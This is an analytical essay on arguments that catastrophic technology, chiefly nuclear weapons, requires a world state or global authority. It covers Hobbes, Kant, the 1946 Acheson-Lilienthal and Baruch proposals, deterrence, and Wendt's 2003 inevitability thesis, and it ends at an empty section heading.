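# World-state and global-governance arguments as remedies for catastrophic technology

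## What a world state is and why dangerous technology is said to require one

World government means all humankind living under one political authority. No such government has existed, though people have proposed one since antiquity for very different reasons. In the early fourteenth century, the poet Dante wanted a universal monarch because he thought two equal rulers in dispute need a judge above them both. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed a permanent federation of Europe's princes to end their wars. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 gave prominence to a narrower reason, the weapons themselves. In a 1946 appeal quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Albert Einstein called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons".

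Scholars still defend and dispute the core argument of Einstein's appeal, that some technologies have become too destructive for a world of separate sovereign states and that only an authority above those states can keep civilisation safe from them. Later writers have extended this argument to technologies other than nuclear weapons.

### Anarchy and the state

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states. Relations between states can still be orderly. France and Japan trade, sign treaties and exchange ambassadors, and the theorist Hedley Bull argued that states can share working norms without a government over them, in what he called international society. But if a state breaks a treaty, no higher authority can make it comply.

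A state in that position has to look after its own safety. This creates the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in turn. Immanuel Kant argued in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a standing army looks ready for war whatever its purpose, so neighbours enlarge their own forces in a contest with no natural limit. He thought that even a large hoard of money could provoke a pre-emptive attack. Thomas Hobbes had found the same logic among individuals. Where people distrust one another, he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), the most reasonable defence is "Anticipation", which means mastering others before they grow strong enough to be a threat. He added that a few people who enjoy conquest can force everyone else to expand too, including those who would have been content with what they had.

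The collective action problem arises instead from cost. Several actors would all gain from solving a problem, but each would rather somebody else paid, so each waits to "free ride" and nobody acts. Campbell Craig, in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), gives the example of climate change, where a country enjoys a stable climate whether or not it cuts its own emissions. Dangerous technology can involve both problems at once, because states build the weapon out of fear and are tempted to leave the expense of inspections and safeguards to others.

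Inside a country these problems are usually milder, because there is a state. The German sociologist Max Weber defined the state by its means, since states have pursued almost every conceivable end. A state, Weber wrote in *Politics as a Vocation*, is a group of people who, inside their own territory, have made good a claim to the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". Other people may still use force, but only as far as the state permits. A licensed security guard who restrains a thief is acting within the monopoly; a gang that collects protection money is defying it. A world state is what results if the territory in Weber's definition becomes the whole planet: a single authority with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. (Alexander Wendt, the best-known recent theorist of the world state, builds a more demanding four-part definition on Weber's.)

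### Who holds the weapons, who decides, and who may leave

Writers on this subject use half a dozen terms for political order above the state, often loosely. Three practical questions distinguish the main arrangements better than their names do.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weapons? | Who decides? | May a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World state | One authority, which alone can license organised violence | That authority, with binding force | No |
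| World government, in the strict sense | Global institutions; states disarm | A global legislature and courts with powers of enforcement | No |
| Federation | The centre holds the main forces; members may keep lesser ones | The centre on the matters its constitution assigns to it, members on the rest | Not usually at will |
| Collective security | The members, who promise to act together against an aggressor | A council, or the member governments case by case | Usually |
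| Global governance | The members | Treaties, agencies and networks of officials, mostly by consent | Usually |

The strict sense of world government in the table follows the legal scholar Richard Falk, who says it requires at least the compulsory settlement of disputes, the disarmament of states, an enforceable global legislature and some central leadership. Falk himself prefers to do without such a government. Craig uses the term much more broadly, for every scheme from stronger international agencies to a full world state. Anne-Marie Slaughter defends global governance, the loosest arrangement, which she describes as regulation "without coercion" through networks of national officials. The term "global governance" can also cover any way of solving problems between states, including a world state.

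Real and proposed institutions often have some powers of a state but not others. The European Union makes law that binds its members, but they control their own armed forces, and Craig points out that the Union could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war. Britain later left the Union. Under Saint-Pierre's plan, princes would have kept their soldiers, but a permanent congress would have judged their disputes, the alliance would have been irrevocable, and all the members would have waged war at shared expense on any prince who defied it.

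The right to leave matters a great deal when the purpose is to contain a weapon, because a member that leaves with its arsenal, or with the knowledge of how to build one, can bring back the danger the arrangement was meant to remove. Because the purpose is containment, an institution could also be quite narrow and still do what its advocates want. An inspectorate that could shut down any reactor on earth, but had no say over schools or taxes, would fall well short of a world state. The general term "global authority" covers any body able to bind all states on matters of catastrophic technology, whether or not it is a full world state. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is a related but more abstract idea.

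### The argument in five premises

Versions of the argument differ in detail, but most of them need something like the following.

1. Some technology can devastate civilisation.
2. Under anarchy, somebody will eventually use or release it.
3. No remedy short of a global authority removes that danger.
4. People can create such an authority.
5. The authority's own dangers are smaller than the danger it removes.

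If all five premises hold, humanity has strong reason to create a global authority. Premise 1 is least controversial in the nuclear case, where Craig writes of a war that could destroy most of the human race. For any other technology, Premise 1 needs separate evidence.

The argument depends mainly on the word "eventually" in premise 2. Craig quotes the novelist Martin Amis's complaint that deterrence cannot last "between now and the death of the sun", and lists the ways it might fail: a faulty warning system, a leader who panics, a third party who provokes an exchange. The reasoning is simple probability. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent, and five centuries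 below 1 per cent.

This is persuasive only if the yearly risk stays up. A risk that began at 1 per cent and halved every decade would leave about an 82 per cent chance that the catastrophe never happened. So a defender of premise 2 has to show that states left to themselves will not keep driving the risk down, not just that deterrence is imperfect. Decades without nuclear war do not settle that question for either side.

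Premise 3 rules out less drastic remedies. Craig considers two technical ones and finds both weak. An enemy can defeat missile defences with decoys, jamming or simply more missiles, and no leader could be certain that a disarming first strike would destroy every enemy weapon. Advocates of global governance propose a political remedy, which is to strengthen existing institutions step by step. Wendt replies that such institutions cannot stop "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers", since the powers still have the weapons.

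The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a global authority would work. Even if nothing less would be enough, a global authority might also fail. Kenneth Waltz, the leading figure in neorealism, which explains state behaviour by the pressures of anarchy, thought a world government would pursue its own interests and that struggles against it could produce civil wars. A civil war between factions with nuclear weapons would be no better than a war between states. If deterrence is judged by whether it can last for centuries, a world state should be judged the same way.

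The obvious objection to premise 4 is that nations so different in ideology and culture would never agree on a common government. Craig replies that warring groups have repeatedly merged into larger units, and that seventy years before he wrote, a union including France and Germany would have sounded insane. This is a fair answer to the claim that such mergers never happen, but many of them came by conquest, and the American writer James Burnham thought a world state could come about in no other way. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, commenting on Saint-Pierre in 1756, had already said that only a revolution could establish the federation, and that it might do more harm in the moment than it would prevent for ages. Rousseau's worry also affects premise 5, because the harm done in founding the authority should be weighed along with the dangers of living under it.

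People who defend a world state may be making any of three separate claims, that it is inevitable, necessary or desirable. The claim of necessity is that humanity needs a global authority if it is to be secure from the technology. The first three premises support that claim but have no bearing on whether anyone can build such an authority. Around 1960, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two prominent American realists, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but, as Craig notes, they had no answer for how to get the United States and the Soviet Union to accept one.

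The claim that a world state is desirable for safety depends on all five premises, including the final comparison of dangers. Someone could also want a world state for other reasons, such as relieving global poverty, while believing that deterrence works fully. The claim that a world state is inevitable depends instead on a causal process that will produce one whatever people intend. That process might lead to a dreadful world empire, so proving that a world state is coming would not show that anyone should welcome it.

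An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* similarly divides the objections into claims that world government is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Some reasons for thinking it undesirable have nothing to do with security. The political theorist Michael Walzer feared that a strong world government would wear away distinct cultures and communities, which could happen even if it kept everyone perfectly safe.

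### Hobbes on persons and states

The argument from dangerous technology is modelled on Hobbes's argument for the ordinary state. Hobbes argued that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of allies, so nobody is safe by strength alone. Without a common power to restrain them, people fight over gain, out of distrust and for reputation. Hobbes counted the whole period in which fighting is a standing possibility as war. People farm and build little in such a period because they can't count on keeping the results. Promises don't protect them either, because nobody can enforce them, and "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". Each person therefore has reason to authorise one man or one assembly to wield the strength of all, provided that everybody else does the same.

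Hobbes did not extend his argument for a sovereign to relations between states, because he thought anarchy among states does not produce the misery of anarchy among individuals. He described kings as facing one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies in each other's countries, and he called this a posture of war. But kings in this posture also protect "the Industry of their Subjects", so farmers can still plant and merchants can still trade behind a guarded frontier. Hobbes thought leagues between states were lawful, and useful for as long as they lasted.

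That exemption for states depends on what weapons can do. In 1651 a state at war could usually protect much of ordinary life behind its armies, but no army can protect a city from a thermonuclear missile. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued in the 1990s that destructive technology had made states as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals. Nuclear one-worldism is the view that nuclear weapons therefore make a fundamental change in the world political order necessary for security. The analogy between states and individuals is still imperfect, because a state with missiles hidden in submarines can retaliate after a devastating attack, while a murdered man cannot. Deterrence therefore works on states in a way it never did on individuals in the state of nature.

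### Kant's three doubts

Kant took the analogy between persons and states more seriously than Hobbes did. In 1784, as Pauline Kleingeld recounts in *Kant's Theory of Peace* (2006), he wanted states to leave their lawless condition the same way individuals had, by entering a federation with the power to coerce its members. By 1795 he was recommending a voluntary league without that power. He still held that reason points to a world republic, but he had three doubts about reaching one.

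Kant doubted that anyone could govern on the scale of a world state. He wrote that laws lose their force as the range of a government grows. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he added that a very large state of states could no longer protect all its members. Kleingeld explains that he did not think dividing it into several smaller unions would help, because they would stand in the same lawless relation to one another as the states had before. Critics reply that Kant was generalising from the limited experience of his century. They have a point, since a message that took weeks to cross an empire in 1795 now takes less than a second. But faster communication does not by itself make people see a distant law as their own or obey it.

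Kant also expected states to refuse to join a world republic. He complained that they reject in practice what is correct in theory, so the world must make do with a "negative surrogate", an expanding league that holds war back without ever ruling it out. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), finds a principle in this position, though many readers have taken it as a surrender to political realism. When people leave the state of nature, they go from having no law to having some, which on Kant's view is always a gain, even if the new state is a bad one. States already have law inside them, so forcing them into a union overrides their citizens' self-government and may destroy rights those citizens have already won. On this reading, no coalition of great powers has the right to compel the rest to join, even with good intentions. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the technology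 is too dangerous to wait for universal consent.

Kant's last doubt about a world state was that a single power that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and finally sink into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he feared. Kleingeld holds that Kant objected to forcing states into a union, and that he never claimed a world state would be more likely to turn despotic than its members. Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), answers that by Kant's own account most states began in violence, so a violent founding cannot be what makes a state despotic. Fang thinks the danger lies in how a world state would work once established. Its business would be too remote from ordinary lives to sustain public debate, and its rulers, with no rivals to fear, would lose their incentive to leave people the freedom that a strong economy depends on.

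Deudney draws the opposite conclusion from the same absence of rivals. Governments have long used foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreigners to point to. Both effects seem real, and neither man's reasoning shows which would be stronger. The stakes are unequal, though, because victims of a world tyranny could not flee abroad or hope for outside help, as victims of an ordinary tyranny sometimes can.

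## 1944 to 1962: attempts to put atomic weapons under one authority

The first serious proposals for a global authority over a weapon came while only one country could build it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr began urging Western leaders to arrange international control of atomic energy before a race for the bomb began. Roosevelt and Churchill turned him down, but in November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed a month later, on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. It had a veto there, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

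### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the first detailed American plan. A board of five State Department consultants wrote it: three company executives, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency. Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee supervised the work.

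The consultants thought a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb would be worthless, and they had little more faith in inspecting national plants. Most of the work of making a bomb is the same as that of making nuclear fuel, so an inspector would have to judge whether a lawful plant was secretly diverting a little of its product. If no country were allowed to run such a plant, the inspector would only have to find one to show a violation. So the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out every dangerous step itself and license the rest.

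| Activity | Who would do it | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority alone | It owns or leases every useful deposit and keeps surveying for new ones |
| Enriching uranium, making plutonium | The Authority alone | It owns and runs the plants |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority alone | It learns of new dangers before anyone else |
| Power reactors using "denatured" fuel, which is unfit for bombs without difficult reprocessing | Countries and firms | Licences, and some supervision of design and operation |
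| Small research reactors, medical and scientific isotopes | Countries, firms and universities | Licences and light inspection |

The Authority's own research was meant to attract able scientists, who would then be able to recognise cheating. The consultants gave it no means of punishing violators and relied instead on warning. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that a government seizing those on its soil would reveal its intentions while other countries still had time to respond, using the plants on theirs. The Authority would therefore have a worldwide monopoly of uranium but not of organised violence. The plan also preserved a kind of deterrence after the bombs themselves were gone. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, credits the writer Jonathan Schell with developing this idea of Oppenheimer's.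 Schell argued that the ability to rebuild weapons would continue to deter attack in a world that had none.

The plan set the order in which the United States would give up its lead, but no dates. The United States would first tell the UN commission enough theory to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save up to a year for a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb. The United States would share most of the remaining science once the Authority existed, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. The Authority would take physical control of raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives. Acheson's committee stressed that nothing in the plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date. In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on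 the transition, the consultants added that if the plan broke down halfway, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This was meant to reassure Americans, but a Soviet reader would have found it a good reason to refuse.

### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority and nearly all its powers. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his one major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had left out to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

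In the speech, known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch asked for swift and certain penalties for holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work or running a dangerous project without its licence. The UN Charter allowed any of the five great powers to veto such a penalty, and Baruch wanted an exception for atomic violations so that no accused state could block its own punishment. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

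Baruch was also firmer about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when an adequate control system was working and the punishments were in place. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, similarly advised Baruch that no treaty should limit American production until inspection methods had proved effective in tests. But Baruch offered to share some information immediately and more at each stage.

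Nobody had settled what the punishment would be. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946) record Baruch's team discussing this with senior officers that August. One general said that if the world kept no bombs, any country that secretly built some would have a great advantage. An aide answered that a violator could strike with very little warning if some bombs remained. One officer suggested that the United States hold a stockpile in trust for the Security Council, but Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, doubted that other nations would accept it. Another wanted to divide the components among several powers so that none could use them alone, but then a great power could veto their assembly, and the delay would defeat the purpose of having them. The delegation faced the question of who holds the force, which Weber's definition of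 the state answers, and it had no answer that left the states sovereign.

### Why both sides refused

In a top-secret memorandum of early 1946, before either plan existed, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that no inspection system could be perfect in a world of fully sovereign nations, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". Even a violator that was caught could use its veto to escape UN sanctions. They thought the ultimate solution was a world state, which they called "as yet apparently unattainable". They still wanted the government to keep looking for a workable system because they were certain the alternative was an arms race.

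A standard of ninety-nine per cent would be high for most treaties, but it is too low for atomic disarmament, because a few hidden bombs give their owner a monopoly once everybody else has disarmed. The gain from cheating therefore grows as other states comply more fully. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the August meeting that it would not be hard to hide any uranium enrichment process inside one of America's larger factories.

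Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, argues that this fear decided the matter in Washington. News of Soviet atomic espionage broke in February 1946, and no president could risk handing over the bomb and then discovering that Moscow had secretly built its own. The American army was also demobilising fast while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the bomb offset the Soviet advantage in troops.

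The Soviet government wanted the opposite order, which meant each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, leaving measures to check compliance until later. He rejected any limit on the veto. The treaty would have disarmed the only country with a bomb in return for a promise that others would not build one, while leaving Soviet research free of inspection for the time being.

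Craig thinks Stalin's main question was who would run the agency. Only the United States had the scientists and administrators to staff it and the forces to act against a violator, so an international authority would in practice be American. Stalin was also already building a bomb and knew the Americans were aware of it. If he accepted Baruch's terms, he would expose his country to punishment he could not veto.

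Stalin made some concessions on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council's system, where the veto still applied. At the end of December, the UN commission endorsed the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and by early 1947 it had effectively failed.

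### Whether the offer was sincere

Historians disagree about what the Americans intended. Craig holds that Truman had already given up on international control and used Baruch to avoid the blame. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* he goes further, writing that the plan's authors quietly intended that its failure would leave both countries free to continue their bomb programs. The Department of Energy's historians describe a six-month deadlock but do not call the offer a ruse. They attribute American firmness to fear of giving up a deterrent without adequate controls.

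The August notes support both views. John Hancock, Baruch's deputy, said the delegation had no intention of compromising on basic principles, and Admiral Richmond Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs, whatever the public believed. Groves wanted the negotiations conducted so that, if Russia refused, the world and especially American scientists would support whatever Washington did next. Yet Eberstadt objected to preparing a fallback plan because people would suspect that the first one had been designed to fail. The group also spent much of the afternoon on practical questions, such as where to put the plants and who would certify that each stage was complete, which suggests that they took the plan seriously. They seem to have believed that their terms were the least that would work, and to have had little hope that Moscow would accept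 them.

The doubts apply equally to Moscow. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the bomb up. The Wilson Center suggests that Stalin wanted a reasonable-looking alternative to the Baruch Plan mainly to deny the Americans any political advantage from their monopoly.

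A more generous American offer would therefore probably have failed as well. Craig concludes that neither government would have disarmed for anything less than an authoritative world government, and he later used this conclusion against Deudney's proposal for a looser union. It is a fair reading of the American fear of cheating, which makes a world state look more necessary. But Stalin's objection makes one look less attainable, because if he would not let an American-run agency control his uranium, he would hardly have let an American-run government control his army.

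For a short time, only one country had to be persuaded to disarm. The Joint Chiefs had estimated that a great power would need fifteen to twenty years to build a bomb from scratch on its own, or five to seven with help from more advanced industrial nations. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested one in August 1949.

### World government and its critics

Einstein had proposed something more ambitious than either plan. In a magazine interview in November 1945, he said that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union should found a world government and give it the secret of the bomb. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more. For a few years world government was a respectable popular cause in America. *Reader's Digest* serialised a book by the campaigner Emery Reves, and as late as 1950 a Senate subcommittee considered motions supporting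 world federalism.

Einstein hoped the Soviet Union would join willingly, but the British philosopher Bertrand Russell did not count on it. While only the United States had atomic bombs, he argued that the West should press Moscow into an international authority, even at the risk of war. Scholars still dispute whether he wanted a war or hoped the threat would be enough. Craig, who reports the argument as a call to wage war on the Soviet Union, finds "a perverse logic" in it. If only a world government can prevent nuclear war and one great power will never consent, the only way left to create that government is to fight that power before it has bombs. But this means starting the kind of war the government is supposed to prevent, and such a war became far more dangerous after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

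In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that nations would have to become a community before they could live under one government. Supporters of world government imagined that signing a constitution and living under it would create that community. Niebuhr replied that a government can use police against a few lawbreakers, but can't hold a society together by force if it has no other bonds. People obey because they already share habits, loyalties and some idea of justice, and he thought the world had too little of any of these. The American constitution fit his argument, since the thirteen colonies had already fought a war together. He didn't expect fear of the bomb to unite nations either, because peoples had often united out of fear of a common enemy but never out of fear of one another.

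This is a strong objection to founding a world government by treaty. It is weaker as a general rule, because many states created the nations they now govern, through schools, conscription and a common language imposed over generations. But they usually had to conquer the territory first, which raises Russell's problem again. Niebuhr's later view that a world state was logically necessary doesn't contradict his essay, which was about whether anyone could create one.

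Hans Morgenthau changed his mind sharply about a world state. In 1947 he warned that it could become a "totalitarian monster". Ten years later he told a Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament would amount to world government, since nothing weaker could verify and enforce it. By about 1960, with hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles in service, he wrote that the danger required merging all sovereignties into one state with a monopoly on the most destructive weapons.

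Morgenthau offered no way to reach a world state, and Craig explains why. Morgenthau thought countries arm because they are competing for power, so they will not disarm until they have settled the competition. He saw the Cold War as a contest over which system would prevail, and he did not think diplomats could settle it by bargaining. He expected it to end when one system proved better at meeting human needs. The West could end it sooner by disarming alone or by conquering the Soviet Union, but he found both unacceptable. That left negotiation over particular disputes, modest arms control and waiting. Deudney has suggested that fear of tyranny held Morgenthau back. Craig replies that the remark about a monster dates from 1947, and that by 1960 Morgenthau saw tyranny as a problem to solve in designing a world state, no longer as a reason to do without one.

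John Herz, a German-born political scientist, gave the historical version of the argument in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957). He argued that people had accepted the modern state because it protected them. Its frontiers and fortresses formed a hard shell that an enemy normally had to break before harming the people inside. Blockade and bombing had weakened that protection, and nuclear missiles ended it because they pass over the shell. The loss of protection removes Hobbes's reason for exempting kings from a common sovereign. Herz expected that a state unable to protect its people would eventually lose its claim on them, but in 1968 he conceded that territorial states were proving more durable than he had predicted, partly because the nuclear powers had made their weapons almost impossible to use.

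### Deterrence as the cheaper remedy

Mutual deterrence makes starting a war suicidal, because each side can still destroy the other after a surprise attack. The Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments. Craig argues that they then settled for mutual deterrence because it was easier than anything the reformers had offered. Neither government had to trust the other's promises, admit foreign inspectors to its factories or obey an authority it did not control.

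Deterrence also makes the Joint Chiefs' 99 per cent problem much less serious. Ten hidden bombs would be decisive in a disarmed world but would change very little between two countries that each have thousands. Small-scale cheating is no longer worth the trouble, so imperfect inspection is good enough. This is one reason the superpowers could sign treaties limiting tests and missiles in the following decades, after failing in 1946 to agree on abolishing a handful of bombs.

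No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Deudney notes that many people in the first fifteen years expected nuclear war to come soon unless the world changed its political order. It did not come soon, but the claim that deterrence will eventually fail is much harder to test. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same every year from the end of 1962 to the end of 2026, the chance of getting through those 64 years without one would have been about one in a thousand at 10 per cent a year and about one in twenty-seven at 5 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against risks that high. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been about 53 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 94 per cent. Neither of these lower risks would make the absence of nuclear war surprising, although the difference between them matters a great deal over several centuries.

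The yearly figure has to come from other evidence, which is mixed. Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear deterrence so reliable that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war. Deudney answers that historians now know the Cuban crisis came much closer to nuclear use than people believed, and that accidents with weapons and their control systems have been alarmingly common. He attributes much of the peace to luck. A defender of deterrence can reply that none of these incidents led to war, and that fear made leaders careful when it mattered. That is plausible for Cuba, where Kennedy and Khrushchev both drew back, but fear does not fix a faulty warning system. Deudney also points out that a nuclear war would do more damage than the early writers knew. In the 1980s scientists calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests across whole continents, including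 in countries outside the war.

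## 2003: Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Niebuhr and Morgenthau had called a world state necessary without explaining how one would come about. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist then at the University of Chicago, offered an explanation in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He argued that anarchy will eventually undermine itself and produce a world state, even if nobody wants one. In his account, states and individuals struggle to make others treat them as subjects with rights. Anarchy lets them pursue that struggle by war, but it also drives them to build weapons that make war intolerable.

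Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning he thinks states' behaviour depends on shared ideas about who they are and how they should treat one another, as well as on their power. International relations scholars in the United States and Europe named him most often when a 2017 survey asked who had most influenced the field in the past twenty years, according to his curriculum vitae (Wendt 2025). But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called him "somewhat of an outlier" in the debate over world government, where practically nobody supports a coercive, centralised one.

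In a draft from January 2003, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 years. The published article gives "100–200(?) years", and he added that nothing in the argument depends on the figure. But the date matters to anyone who wants a world state as protection from a weapon. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 200 years would be about 13 per cent.

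### How an end-state can explain anything

Wendt's explanation is teleological: it explains a system's behavior by the end state towards which the system develops. Most social scientists reject such explanations, partly because they seem to let the future cause the past. Wendt answers with the example of a growing embryo. A puppy does not try to become a dog, but it will become one unless illness or an accident stops it. Its cells react to their surroundings, and its DNA limits what those reactions can build. All of these causes act in the present, but a biologist who did not know what an adult dog looks like would miss part of the reason the puppy grows as it does.

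Wendt finds similar processes in society. The economist Thomas Schelling showed how local choices can add up to an outcome almost nobody wanted. In his model of an all-white neighbourhood, a few white families leave when the first black family moves in, more leave after the second, and eventually none remain, although hardly any of them objected to a mixed neighbourhood. Waltz's theory of the balance of power shows how fixed conditions can shape the outcome from above. Anarchy eliminates states that fail to balance against threats, so over time only those that balance remain, whether or not their leaders understand why.

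Wendt combines the two ideas. States and people interact locally, and the rules of whatever kind of anarchy they live in limit what they can do. The rules hold until conflicts they cannot contain upset them, and the system then settles under stricter rules. This repeats until the system reaches an arrangement that nothing inside it will upset, which Wendt thinks is a world state. Similarly, a marble on a bumpy hillside may rest in several hollows, but it will end up at the bottom if something keeps shaking the hill.

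Wendt qualifies the word "inevitable" in a note. A shock from outside the system of states, such as an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse, could prevent a world state, just as disease can kill a puppy. His list omits nuclear war, which would come from inside the system, out of the same arms competition that he relies on to push states together. He suggests that the painful memory of a regional nuclear war might help to unite people. That could be true of a small war, but a large one could end the process, and the theory gives no reason to expect a world state to form first.

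Wendt admits that it is hard to know how the world system will develop, because there is only one and it has not finished developing, whereas biologists have watched many puppies become dogs. His main evidence is an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. He also suggests studying how existing states formed and simulating the process on a computer.

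Carneiro's numbers show an enormous consolidation. But at the same average rate, it would take about another 2,000 years to get from 200 states to one, and the count might stop falling before then. Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, a talk at Hiram College, replied that a sceptic has to explain why consolidation would stop, perhaps with two last states balancing each other for ever. He found that implausible. Yet much of the earlier consolidation happened through conquest, and two powers that can each destroy the other have a strong reason not to attempt it.

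### What would count as a world state

Wendt deliberately chose a demanding definition, because under a looser one someone could claim that the United Nations was already a world state. Following Weber, he gives a state four defining features. The first is a monopoly of force, meaning that the people who control organised violence act as a team and cannot decide separately to use it. The second is legitimacy, meaning that the state's subjects think its rule is right. A monarchy, a communist state or even a dictatorship can be legitimate in this sense, but an armed gang that rules only by fear cannot.

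A state is also sovereign, with the exclusive right to enforce the law. Wendt borrows from the German jurist Carl Schmitt the idea that sovereignty is ultimately the power to decide, without answering to anyone, that certain people are outside the community and that the state may kill them. Finally, a state can pursue goals as a person does, because its members think of themselves as a "We" and put the group's decisions above their private judgement.

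For a world state to exist, all countries would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats and expect to settle disputes peacefully. Wendt calls this a universal security community. They would also need universal collective security, treating a threat to one as a threat to all. Finally, they would need a supranational authority that makes binding decisions about the use of force. Cooperation would then be compulsory, as it is for citizens inside a country.

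This world state could still be very decentralised. Countries could keep control of their culture, economies and local politics. They could even keep their armies, which would carry out enforcement for the world state, somewhat as NATO members contribute forces to joint operations. The world state would not need a single leader with the final word, as long as its members could reach binding decisions. Wendt thought the European Union was already close to meeting his requirements within its region, and that a "completed" EU on a world scale would be a world state. In the talk, he offered as a slogan that there should be no national violence without UN authorisation.

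Such a state would be easier to accept than a centralised world government, but it is less obviously a remedy for dangerous weapons. A member that kept its army might also keep its missiles, and the definition leaves open who would hold them. Baruch's delegation had struggled with the same question in 1946. Wendt's requirement that everyone with weapons act as a team answers it only if the members have come to think as a team, so much depends on his account of how that would happen.

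### Why fear of destruction is not enough

Herz and Deudney had already argued that nuclear missiles leave states unable to protect their people, which makes it useful to organise security on a larger scale. Deudney treated the technology as coming from outside the system of states and claimed only that integration was probable. Wendt argues that anarchy produces the technology. States caught in the security dilemma can compete by building more of the same weapons, but a better weapon may decide a war, so some of them look for one. Those that find it gain an advantage, and the others have to copy it or risk destruction. Each round raises the minimum technology a state needs to be safe and makes a war between equals more destructive.

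The competition rewards weapons that win wars, and these are not always the most destructive ones. The largest nuclear bombs date from around 1960, and both superpowers later moved to smaller and more accurate warheads. Still, weapons have clearly become more destructive over several centuries. Wendt concedes that the argument from nuclear weapons has limited force while only a few states own them, and he expects it to grow stronger if they spread.

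Wendt does not think this pressure could produce a world state by itself. He takes two reasons from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, whose *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) examined the claim that Hobbes's case for government now applies to states. One is that deterrence protects states as it never protected individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. This makes anarchy bearable, so states may prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War.

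Kavka's other reason is that getting out of anarchy is harder than continuing to obey an existing government, which is what Hobbes wanted to persuade his readers to do. Everyone might be safer if everyone submitted to a common power, but whoever submits first is at the mercy of the rest, and nobody can trust the authority to enforce the bargain until it exists. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position in 1946, when each wanted the other to take the first risk. Even if everyone did submit, the soldiers and police who enforced the bargain would need protection from one another, which would require another power above them with the same problem.

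Wendt concludes that a world state cannot come from self-interested states recalculating their gains and losses. Their idea of who belongs to their group has to widen until it includes everybody.

### The struggle for recognition

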